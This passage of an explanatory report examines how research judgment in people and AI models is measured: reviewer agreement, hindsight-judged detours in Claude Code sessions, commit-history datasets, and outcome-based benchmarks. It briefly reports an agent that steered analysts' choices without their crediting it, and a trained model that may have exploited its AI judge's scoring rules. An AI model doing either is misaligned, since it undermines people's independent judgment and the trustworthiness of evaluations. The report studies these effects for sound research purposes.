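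On the same measure, reviewer agreement was 66.0% for papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to another conference, ICLR, in 2024. Si and colleagues think reviewers agree more on papers than on ideas mostly because only papers contain results. That is plausible, but conference reviewers may also discuss a paper before settling on scores, which could raise agreement.

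NeurIPS has twice tested the consistency of its peer review. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence had two separate committees review about 170 of the 1,678 submissions, as they report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers in 2014 (25.9%) and 203 of 882 in 2021 (23.0%). Random decisions at the same acceptance rates would have produced 37.5% and 35.1% disagreement, so kappa was about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021.

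The 2021 committees agreed on 77% of papers, the same percentage that Baig and colleagues report for their filtered pairs. But kappa was much lower for the committees, because both rejected most papers and so would often have agreed by chance. Each committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. One recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That is only 8% less disagreement than chance would produce. Like the medicinal chemists, reviewers seem to agree more about what to reject than about what is outstanding. A researcher choosing among several sensible next experiments needs to judge which are outstanding.

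Some of the disagreement arose because borderline papers had to be either accepted or rejected. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the 203 disputed papers what had happened and received feedback on 99. In 48% of responses, respondents said that the paper could have gone either way and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. In some cases, one committee had found a faulty proof or similar earlier work that the other had missed.

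More information doesn't remove the differences entirely. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed on the papers' relative merits about a third of the time, even though they presumably knew the papers far better than any reviewer did.

For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of model-written ideas from 105 computer scientists. At least two experts judged each of 3,888 pairs. The paper reports 56.8% agreement on overall quality but a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 (alpha is a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two raters). These figures look inconsistent, since 56.8% agreement on a simple choice between two ideas would give a kappa of only 0.14.

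The experts could also call a tie or say that both ideas were bad. The 56.8% may therefore count only exact matches, while alpha treats it as a near miss when one expert picks a winner and another calls a tie. The model results support this reading. If two experts agreed on only 56.8% of simple either-or choices, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match about 68% of individual verdicts, but the best model matched 72.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably reproduce expert preferences, but without a human score on the same scale, it is unclear how far the best model falls short.

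### Novelty, feasibility and cost

Proposal labels may also reflect qualities other than those that make a good next step. In the reviews that Si and colleagues collected, overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Reviewers apparently gave little weight to whether a team could carry out the idea.

Baig and colleagues found a similar pattern indirectly. They had five models label which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more tractable. Researchers tended to prefer the proposals labeled more novel and less tractable, though they might have judged these qualities differently themselves. The instructions had also told researchers not to worry much about scope, because it could be adjusted later.

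That instruction is reasonable for comparing early proposals but would be a poor one for choosing tonight's experiment. In our example, the data check came first only because it took two hours instead of eight. A model trained on proposal labels might learn to discount that difference and recommend a more interesting experiment that delays finding the fault.

### Scoring the same idea twice

Baig and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rescore a proposal without a discussion in between. So, unlike the chemists' repeated choices, their data can't separate researchers' own inconsistency from lasting differences of opinion.

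In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven ideas in their own fields on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. The team included the same human-written idea both times without telling them. The scores for that idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.59. This measures how closely repeated ratings match, and 1 would mean that every researcher gave the same score twice.

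The typical random error in one score was about 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the errors follow a bell curve and a researcher really considers one idea two points better than another, a single round of scoring would still put the idea they consider worse ahead about 19% of the time. The researcher's preferences from two separate rounds would agree only about 70% of the time.

There is little sign that standards moved in a consistent direction, although Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as drift. The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance, and the weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change detectably. The study mainly shows that individual scores are unreliable, a problem a developer can reduce by averaging several scores from the same person.

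The team also adjusted an AI system to match the first round of scores, then used it to choose new ideas for the second. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points over the same period, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system's apparent gain disappeared. Correcting for each researcher's change on the repeated idea gave an estimated effect of −0.16, with a plausible range from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real improvement of 0.29 is still possible. The correction added a lot of noise because each researcher had only one repeated idea.

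Standards probably change over longer periods, because a proposal that was new in February may be routine by June. Baig and colleagues collected their scores between March and June 2026 but told everyone to judge as if it were 1 February. Anyone who reuses such scores a year later could ask the same researchers to rescore a few of the proposals, once as of the original date and once as of the current date. If those two sets of scores differ by more than the researchers' usual inconsistency, the old scores need replacing.

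## Next steps taken from the records of real projects

Baig and colleagues needed ten researchers to score 135 proposals. Records of finished projects already contain thousands of next-step decisions, often with some sign of how each turned out. Two studies from 2026 turn such decisions into labels without asking experts to score them. Anthropic had a model judge steps its researchers had taken and showed it how the work ended. A group at the University of Chicago treated whatever step a team took as the right answer. Both studies cover decisions made partway through a project, so they are closer to next-step judgment than the studies of compounds, designs and proposals.

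### Anthropic's detours

Anthropic's researchers often work in Claude Code, a tool in which a Claude model writes and runs code while a person directs it. For its June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, the company looked at sessions from January to March in which a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered.

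Several Claude models saw only the work from before the detour and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the proposal or the researcher's own step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Opus 4.6 won 55%, Opus 4.7 won 59%, and Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, won 64%. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The rise from 51% to 64% is a difference of about 17 moments, although using the same moments for every model makes the comparison between models more reliable.

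These verdicts are hindsight labels, because the judge's input included what happened after the step. The judge had the actual result of the researcher's step but had to predict what the model's proposal would have led to. Its input also showed which direction eventually worked, which favored proposals that pointed in that direction.

Anthropic tested whether the judge was biased toward Claude's suggestions. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time, so it didn't always favor text from another Claude model. But the test doesn't show that the judge evaluated the proposals on their merits. A judge that ignored the proposals and considered only whether the researcher's step had worked would have preferred the model at every detour and the researcher at every strong moment. The actual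 results show the same pattern, though less strongly.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic estimated in its September update, using internal work records, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The figure measures how much of the work Claude does, not whether its next steps are better than a researcher's.

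### How a good bet becomes a detour

Anthropic says its test "isn't a like-for-like comparison" between models and people, because it deliberately chose moments where the human's step could have been better. Choosing moments this way can have a large effect.

Suppose a training run keeps crashing. Judging from the log, there is a 60% chance that it ran out of memory, a 30% chance that a data file is corrupted and a 10% chance that a processor is faulty. Each takes an hour to check, so the researcher is right to start with memory. In 100 such sessions, she finds the cause on the first check in 60, so those sessions contain no detour. In the other 40, her first check seems to have been a mistake. The corrupted file is the cause in 30 of those 40, or 75%.

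In a test built from the 40 detours, a model that always proposes checking the file would beat the researcher 30 times and never lose to her. Over all 100 sessions, though, it would have found the cause on the first try half as often as she did. A model that shared her judgment would always propose checking memory, and it would not beat her on any of the detours.

The problem is worse when the best step is quick but usually fails. For the team whose run scored 68, the best first step was the two-hour data check. A team that starts with it finds the fault after 10.8 hours on average, compared with 11.4 hours if it starts with the repeat. But the check had only a 20% chance of finding the fault, and otherwise a judge who knew the outcome would consider the two hours wasted.

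The distortion goes away if the test uses a random sample of all moments. In the crash example, the file-checking model would then win 30 comparisons and lose 60. Anthropic's two sets allow a rough version of this calculation. If a fifth of all moments were detours and the rest were strong moves, a model that won 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves would win about 29% overall. It would win half only if detours made up more than two-thirds of all moments. These numbers are only illustrative, because real sessions also contain moments of neither kind, and the 20% is an approximate figure for the models as a group.

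The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude "matched the human's judgment 51% of the time" at difficult junctures, but did not mention that these moments were chosen because the human had done badly. That selection makes Claude's 51% win rate much less impressive than the parity the wording suggests.

Anthropic makes a narrower claim, using the human's step as a fixed standard for comparing models over time. Every model faced the same selected moments, so the selection can't explain the whole rise, but it could have contributed. If the model in the crash example had switched from memory to the file in half its answers, it would have scored higher on detours but lower on strong moments, and its judgment would have become worse. Separate results for each model on the 127 strong moments would help rule this out. If Mythos Preview did as well there as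 Opus 4.5, its higher score on detours would be good evidence of better judgment.

Some of the detours were probably real mistakes. The 60% chance that memory was to blame assumes that nothing in the log pointed to the file. If the log contained a warning about the file and the researcher missed it, a model that noticed the warning deserved to win. The score combines such cases with cases of bad luck, and separating them requires checking what the researcher could have known.

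### Judging a decision by its ending

People find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including how each had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the decision maker's thinking as better when the outcome was good. For gambles, they also rated the thinking as better when the option the person had turned down did badly. Some students said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but outcomes affected theirs anyway.

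Anthropic could test whether a Claude judge shares this bias by giving it the same moment twice, once with the real ending and once with an invented one in which the researcher's check finds the cause. The researcher knew the same things in both versions, so a judge assessing only the decision should give the same verdict both times.

Knowing how a project ended can also help a judge. If the file turns out to be corrupted, the judge knows to look for an early warning, which might be easy to miss in a long log. One judge could use the ending to find such warnings, and others who hadn't seen the ending could decide whether a careful researcher would have acted on them.

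Anthropic's chart includes a "practical ceiling", based on "ideal" answers from a model that had read the whole session. In the crash example, that model would name the right cause at all 40 detours. Anyone who hadn't seen how the session ended could be right at no more than 30, so part of the gap between a model and this ceiling comes from knowing the ending rather than from better judgment.

Hindsight labels could still be useful for training. If they came from all 100 sessions in the crash example, 40 would wrongly count against the memory check but 60 would favor it, so a model trained on enough such labels would learn to check memory first. If the labels came only from detours, the model would learn to start with the file.

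### Whether the step was the researcher's own

The researchers took their detours while working with Claude, so Claude may have suggested some of them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. A Russian-language article, The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, gives more detail. The analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory program. Four times, they chose between two defensible options, such as measuring yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. A coin flip determined which option the agent argued for, and the agent was not allowed to mislead the analysts.

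The analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had no influence. When an analyst had already stated a view and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched in 60% of cases. Anthropic had deliberately made the agent's preferences strong, so the effect in ordinary sessions is probably smaller. The Insider adds that analysts working with AI were faster and made fewer serious errors, so relying on the agent wasn't necessarily unwise.

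But if Claude suggested some of the 129 detours, the test partly compared one Claude model with another in those cases. Opus 4.5 was already available when the sessions began and may have been the assistant in some of them. If it suggested a detour, it would tend to suggest the same thing when asked again, which would lower its score. A newer model could score higher in those cases just by proposing something different.

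The explanations in such records can also be misleading. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent as the source. Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, these analysts didn't have to come up with a plausible reason for their choice, because the agent had already given them one. A developer who wants to use sessions as labels should therefore record who first proposed each step.

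### Decisions recovered from code

Most machine-learning teams keep their code in Git, a program that saves each set of changes as a dated "commit". In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used these commits to reconstruct what teams decided during their projects. Their dataset, ResearchTrails, covers papers accepted at NeurIPS from 2022 to 2025. Claude Code appeared in February 2025, so most of the decisions predate it.

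The group began with about 15,000 papers and found matching repositories for about 5,000. It kept only repositories that had at least five commits over at least 30 days before the paper appeared online and that met several other conditions. More than half of the 5,000 had too few commits. Some of those teams may have uploaded their code only when it was finished, which leaves no history to study.

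OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then read the changes in each remaining repository in order, along with the paper's title and abstract. It classified each commit as irrelevant to the research, part of a decision already on its list, or the start of a new one. For example, if a team rewrites its router (the component that sends each input to a particular part of the model), then updates the training script and plots the results, the three commits become one decision to study the new router as an alternative to the old one. GPT-5.6 Sol had to quote code for every decision, and the system discarded any quotation that didn't match the repository exactly. This prevents invented evidence, but it doesn't show that the team thought of the change as a decision.

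The result was 13,271 decisions from 599 repositories, with a median of 15 per project. About half concern experiments, such as a new dataset or comparison. Another 39% change the proposed method, and 9% are ablations, which here mostly vary the method's settings or compare versions of its components.

Each decision also has a label for what became of it:

| Label | Share | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
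| Retained | 76.3% | Still in effect at the end, or no evidence that the team dropped it |
| Superseded | 12.1% | A later decision took over the same role |
| Abandoned | 11.5% | The team dropped it without a clear replacement |

These labels describe what happened to a choice in the code, not whether it was worth trying. One project in the dataset speeds up models by merging similar pieces of their input. In April 2024 its team replaced a formula for one setting with a fixed value of 0.5, then went back to the formula, so the fixed value is labeled superseded. In May the team compared the formula with nine fixed values. The April trial may have prompted that comparison, in which case it was useful.

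The label "retained" also doesn't mean that a step succeeded. If a comparison with a rival method shows no advantage, the team may well keep the code and report the result. "Retained" is the default when the evidence is unclear, which inflates the share of steps with that label.

### Predicting the next decision

Gong and colleagues used the dataset to test whether models could predict what a team did next. They acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure how good any given research decision is, so they scored each prediction by its similarity to the team's actual decision.

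A judge, again GPT-5.6 Sol, gave up to two points for acting on the same part of the project as the team and up to two for taking the same kind of action, such as adding, replacing or comparing. Exact settings didn't count, because increasing the batch size (how many examples the model processes at once) to 16 or 32 is much the same strategy. The scale gives a lot of partial credit. Replacing the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces) gets two points when the team replaced the optimizer (which adjusts the model's weights), because both are replacements. Decreasing the batch size when the team increased it also gets two, although the decisions are opposites.

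To check the judge, the group had it score paraphrases of real decisions, related but different decisions, and unrelated decisions. The average scores were 4.00, 2.39 and 0.10, respectively.

In the main test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used a team's first one, two or three decisions to predict the next. The group focused on these early steps because predictions got easier with more history, up to about three to five decisions. It tested on 134 repositories and drew the examples and advice from 19 others. Claude Opus 5 wrote the advice, which the group calls "skills". The table gives average scores out of 4.

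| Help given to the model | 1 earlier decision | 2 earlier decisions | 3 earlier decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| Two random project histories | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| The two most relevant histories | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| Advice from the final papers only | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Advice from histories in shuffled order | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| Advice from histories in their real order | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 |

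Advice from the real histories raised the average score by 0.29. Advice from the final papers helped when the model had seen one decision and hurt when it had seen more, so overall it made almost no difference. Shuffling the histories removed most of the benefit, which suggests that the order of decisions contains information that papers omit. When Opus 5 judged the predictions instead, the gain was about the same. Even the best predictions scored well below 2.39, the score for decisions that were related to the real one but deliberately different.

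The advice shows that the model was learning what teams usually do. If a project has data but no way to score results, the model should predict that the team will choose a scoring method. If no rule clearly applies, it should predict the "same category as the most recent decision, acting on the same object", because that is what teams most often do. This is sensible advice for forecasting, and a new researcher could learn from it how projects usually develop, but it doesn't distinguish what good teams do from what most teams do.

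### Training on the step taken

Gong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the early decisions of 125 projects. They first adjusted it to give a higher probability to the decision each team had actually made next. In symbols, training increased the sum of

log π(aₜ | p, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is the team's decision at step t, p is the instruction, and π is the probability the model assigns. The model continued to assign higher probabilities to the real decisions in held-out projects, but after three passes through the data its own predictions stopped getting closer to them.

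The group then trained the model with reinforcement learning. For each situation, the model produced eight proposals, and the judge scored each from 0 to 4. Training made proposals that scored above the average of the eight more likely and those below it less likely. If seven proposals score 1 and one scores 3, the average is 1.25, so the model becomes more likely to produce proposals like the one that scored 3.

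The average score on held-out projects rose from 1.03 to 1.20 in the first stage and to 1.51 in the second. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the rewards and these scores, so the trained model might have learned to score well with that particular judge. Scores from Opus 5, which was not used in training, also rose, from 1.22 at the start to 1.64 at the end. But both judges used the same scoring rules, so a model that exploited a weakness in the rules could have scored higher with both.

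None of this shows that the trained model makes better choices, because the target was the next decision regardless of how it turned out. Gong and colleagues don't describe removing abandoned decisions from the targets. If they kept those decisions, the model could get the highest score for proposing something that the team later dropped.

They do offer some evidence of better suggestions. In two simulated conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol had previously proposed a remedy, but after receiving patterns from the project histories it proposed smaller tests to find out which component needed repair. In our example, this would be like suggesting the removal instead of a bigger model. This would be a real improvement in research taste. But Gong and colleagues chose these two examples, and the similarity score doesn't measure this kind of improvement.

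### What the repository leaves out

The models that predicted decisions received a list of earlier decisions without their results. The extraction process removed the output from notebooks, the files in which researchers often run code and view the results, and kept only basic details of log files. A model given the fact that a team has added two components to its recipe might predict an ablation next, as a matter of routine. Without the score, it can't suggest the repeat on the grounds that 68 is surprisingly low. Anthropic's models had the earlier work from the session, so that test better measures how well a model responds to results, despite its other problems.

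Many next steps also leave no commit. If the team with the 68 repeats the run, someone may type a new seed on the command line. Reading the data doesn't change any code. If the team finds corrupted files and changes the code to skip them, GPT-5.6 Sol might ignore the change, because its instructions excluded routine bug fixes. Of the three steps, the removal is the most likely to appear in the dataset, even if the team did all three and learned most from the data check.

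Ideas that a researcher tries and deletes within a day or so are missing too, so teams probably abandon more than 11.5% of what they try. Projects that never led to a NeurIPS paper are also missing. Anthropic selected moments where the researcher's choice had gone badly, while ResearchTrails contains only projects that went well enough to publish, so neither source shows how often a given kind of step succeeds.

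The records rarely show which options a team rejected. A preference pair needs a rejected option, so a developer who has only the step taken would have to invent one, perhaps by asking a model for an alternative. The team might have rejected that alternative, never thought of it, or planned to do it the following week. Researchers could use ResearchTrails to examine the last possibility by checking how often a "wrong" prediction matches one of the team's next few decisions.

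Reasons are missing by design, because the instructions told GPT-5.6 Sol to "never invent intent, causality, failed experiments, or observations". This precaution is sensible, but it leaves many decisions open to several interpretations. One project tested its method on VGG-19, an older image-recognition network, and later switched to a newer kind called a Swin transformer. The team may have got poor results from VGG-19, decided that it was out of date, or switched because a colleague asked, and a model should draw a different lesson from each reason.

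Finally, the dataset records only one team's decision for each situation, so it can't be used to calculate an agreement rate. If ten teams faced the run that scored 68, and five chose the repeat, three the removal and two the data check, a model that always predicted the most popular choice would fail to match the recorded decision half the time, on average. The closest evidence on agreement is Trehan and Chopra's finding that people often didn't pick the direction a project's own authors had recommended.

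For a direct test, researchers could take moments from sessions and repositories and ask several experts what they would do next. Comparing their answers with the step the team actually took, which serves as the label, would show how much of the label reflects shared judgment and how much reflects one team's habits.

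## Checking judgments about experiments against their results

Most of the studies so far compared researchers' choices with other people's opinions or with the step a team took. Neither comparison shows whether the chosen experiments turned out better than the alternatives. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer because someone carried out the ideas or experiments that people or models had judged. Earlier work in psychology suggests when experts should judge well.

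### When experience makes intuition reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from opposing schools, tried to establish when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career finding flaws in intuitive judgment, while Klein studied experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The situation has to be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had a chance to learn its regularities. A blog summary, *Naturalistic Decision-making or Algorithmic Practice* (2009), describes the second condition as enough experience with rapid feedback.

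Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit seem to have met both conditions. They could detect infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified a set of cues they had been using, some new to the medical literature. Early in his career, by contrast, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would do, but statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. He still felt sure after learning this. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Baig and colleagues' filter for confident labels raised agreement, but nobody has checked whether it made the labels more accurate.

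Some research judgments meet the two conditions better than others. For a given model and test, whether a four-point drop will persist with a new seed is fairly predictable, and a researcher can find out overnight. After repeating 100 runs, she should be able to judge this well, though perhaps not how many repeats she needs. In a 1971 study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, even people who had written statistics textbooks chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition.

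The causes of such drops are harder to learn. Suppose bad data causes 20% of unexplained drops in one laboratory and 35% in another, and a researcher traces the causes of 20 drops a year. She should expect bad data to explain four of them in the first laboratory and seven in the second, but luck could easily change either number by two. She would need several years to tell the two rates apart, and by then her models and datasets would have changed. She gets even less feedback on her judgments about whole projects, and she rarely learns what became of the projects she turned down.

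Kahneman and Klein also describe how a model trained on an expert's labels can be more accurate than the expert. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, then fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time. Medicinal chemists were also inconsistent, so a model trained on their choices could outperform them for the same reason. But averaging out inconsistency doesn't correct a mistake the expert makes every time.

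### Guessing which idea will score higher

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers can tell which of two ideas will work better. They took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and counted the one that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks as the winner. They dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. Because each label compares whole methods, the test measures how well researchers choose between ideas, not how well they choose the next step in a project.

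Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs, with five assigned to each. About two-thirds had published on the topic they judged, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%. A model that Wen and colleagues had trained for the task was right on 29, or 64.4%.

With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill, and part of the model's lead may be luck. Wen and colleagues also scored only the best expert on each topic and got 60.0%, which they treat as a ceiling for people. However, they chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs each, the best would average 69% correct, so the 60.0% isn't evidence that anyone had skill.

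The pairs were probably harder than usual. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset, and their model scored 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Luck alone would rarely produce such a large gap between that score and the model's score on the subset. Nobody measured how well people would do on the full set.

Wen and colleagues report that individual experts matched the majority vote 75.1% of the time, which they compare with agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's vote counts towards the majority, so five people voting at random would match it 69% of the time. The 75.1% implies that any two experts agreed on only about 55% to 63% of pairs. This is slightly more than chance, yet their majority vote was no more accurate than a coin toss. One error the experts shared seems to be a preference for mathematically complex methods. On pairs where the more complex method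 lost, its complexity often misled the experts but not the model.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% before training and 77% after training on 6,000 older pairs of ideas. A correct answer counted only if the model gave it again with the two ideas in reverse order, so guessing at random each time would have scored 25%. Training the model only on which idea won worked best. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, it scored 48%, probably because it learned from its own poor reasoning.

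This case seems to meet Kahneman and Klein's first condition for skilled intuition, a regular environment, but not their second, an adequate chance to learn its regularities. The outcomes are regular enough for a model to learn from 6,000 labeled examples. But no researcher finds out whether 6,000 of her own guesses were right, and she reads mostly about ideas that worked.

Experts did better than chance in neuroscience, where 171 neuroscientists were right about 63.4% of results, compared with 81.4% for language models, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. The models did better than the experts in both tests, but the experts' near-chance score in the first may be due as much to the 45 pairs as to the experts.

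### Ratings before and after the work

Wen and colleagues could look up their outcomes because other people had already done the experiments. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) needed new experiments, so they recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, written by either an expert or a language model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), models had written 24 of the ideas and people 19, each idea took roughly 100 hours to carry out, and 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table shows how the average scores changed between the reviews of the ideas alone and those of the finished projects.

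| Quality | Change for model-written ideas | Change for human-written ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers expected the model-written ones to be more effective than the human-written ones, rating them 6.00 on average against 4.83. Afterwards, the model-written ideas averaged 4.13 and the human-written ones 4.78. This later difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so it doesn't show that the human-written ideas were better, but it doesn't support the reviewers' original preference either.

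Reviewers may be stricter with a finished project because missing comparisons are easier to see there than in a short proposal. That would explain a general fall in scores, but it doesn't easily explain why scores for the human-written ideas held steady on three of the four qualities. The random assignment also makes it unlikely that the model's ideas went to weaker researchers.

In the earlier study of such ideas, reviewers barely agreed with one another. More reviewers per idea would have made the average scores steadier, but the averages would still have been wrong if most reviewers overrated the same kind of proposal. The results concern two groups of ideas, so they don't show how well a reviewer can pick the better of two ideas that both came from human experts. Testing that for many pairs would take a lot of work, since these 43 outcomes alone took more than 4,000 hours.

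### Measuring taste by the compute it saves

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn tested the decisions researchers make after choosing an idea, using eight machine-learning tasks such as selecting training data or modeling human preferences. A researcher, either a person or a model, describes each experiment in words. An agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on one graphics processor and reports the results. Because every researcher works with the same agent, differences in the final score should come mostly from which experiments they chose and what they concluded from them.

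Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, and the best attempt on each task became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn measure a model's taste by how much computing time it saves relative to that baseline. Its compute multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of their two final scores, divided by the time the model took to reach it. Suppose the best expert uses all 40 hours to reach a final score of 72. A model that first reaches 72 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 40/20 = 2, even if it later reaches 75. If a weaker model finishes at 70 after 40 hours, and the expert passed 70 after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take geometric means over six runs per task and then over tasks, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average to 1. They compare models far from the human level with another model and then convert the result.

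Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is roughly like doing in 17 hours what took the best expert 40. The interval is wide because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. OpenAI's older model o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about three hours to match what it achieved in 40. Since the experts and o1 used the same agent to write the code, this is good evidence that experts can choose experiments far better than a weak researcher.

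Jaffe and Sherburn report "a large variance in human performance" but don't break it down by task, so it is less clear how much the experts differed from one another. If two experts take 20 and 40 hours to reach the same score, the faster one becomes the baseline and the slower one has a multiplier of 0.5. A typical expert would therefore fall below 1, perhaps well below. With two or three attempts per task, one unusually good attempt could raise the baseline a lot.

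The experts also had trouble putting their experiments into words. A monitor rejected proposals that would have forced the coding agent to make research decisions itself. It rejected nearly six proposals per attempt in the best human attempts, and about one for every two attempts by Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the rejected human proposals left out necessary details, much as the laser builders' circuit diagram left out the length of the wires. But the monitor explained each rejection, and it rejected the experts' proposals at a 69% lower rate in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. The experts could evidently state much of what they had left out once the monitor pointed out that it was missing.

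TasteVal scores whole attempts, and the best human attempts contained 49 proposed experiments on average, so its scores don't show which steps were good. Crediting each experiment with the rise in the best score so far would give no credit for measuring run-to-run variation, which is how the strongest human attempts began.

### Choosing which candidates to run

Predicting an experiment's exact score is difficult. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four tasks. Recent models were off by about 0.4 times the usual change between consecutive experiments, compared with 0.56 times for always guessing the best score so far. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) also found such forecasts unreliable, so they asked a model only which of two experiments looked more promising.

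Foster and colleagues started with an agent that writes machine-learning programs. At each step, it makes one modification to its best program so far and runs the result. They had it write 15 modifications at a time instead. A research preference model then compared these in pairs in a knockout tournament, with earlier programs and their scores for reference, and only the winner was run. In a second version, the preference model could run pilot experiments of up to five minutes before choosing, such as training on part of the data.

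The team ran each version ten times on each of 20 tasks, with 24 hours of computing per run. On their scale, 0 is the worst result any agent obtained and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose among the modifications | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.684 |
| Preference model that only read them | 0.711 |
| Preference model that also ran pilots | 0.729 |
| Ran all of them and kept the best validation score | 0.748 |
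| Ran all of them and kept the best hidden test score | 0.759 |

The last two rows show how much there was to gain, but they are not practical methods, because the time spent on the losing candidates didn't count towards the 24 hours. Always choosing the candidate with the best validation score added 0.064 to the average. Reading alone captured about 40% of that gain, and pilots captured about 70%. Most of the gap between this agent and the best published results must therefore come from something other than how it chooses among candidates, such as the quality of the modifications it proposes. A method that looked further ahead might still do better than these two rows, by picking a program that scores poorly at first but leads to a good one.

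The evidence for the improvement is fairly weak. A randomly chosen run with either preference model beat a randomly chosen run without one on the same task about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals reach down almost to 50%. With either model, the agent did match the unguided agent's final score after about 15 hours instead of 24. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how well an expert would have chosen.

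While developing the preference models, Foster and colleagues tested them on 1,000 pairs of modifications from earlier runs. In each pair, the correct choice was the modification whose own program or later descendants reached the higher test score. Each step was therefore labeled by its eventual outcome, not just its immediate result. If modification A scores 70 but a later version of it reaches 74, A beats a modification B that scores 71 and never gets past 72. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are biased, because the agent mostly built on programs that already scored well. In this example, the agent might never have built on A, since B scored higher at first.

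On these pairs, three leading models chose correctly 65% to 67% of the time by reading alone. Five minutes of pilots raised accuracy to 79%, and four hours raised it only to 84%. When a short pilot is possible, a team may learn more from it than from another expert's opinion. In our example, the team might train for half an hour with three different seeds before deciding whether to spend eight hours on a full repeat.

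### Running every proposed experiment

For *rTaste*, published in October 2026, Art Kanke of the University of Minnesota gave six models seven recent papers on language models. Each model worked on each paper once alone and once as a small team of copies, proposing five inexpensive follow-up experiments each time. One of the 84 runs failed, which left 83 sets, or 415 experiments. Kanke had agents attempt all of them, which gave him results even for experiments that project records would leave out.

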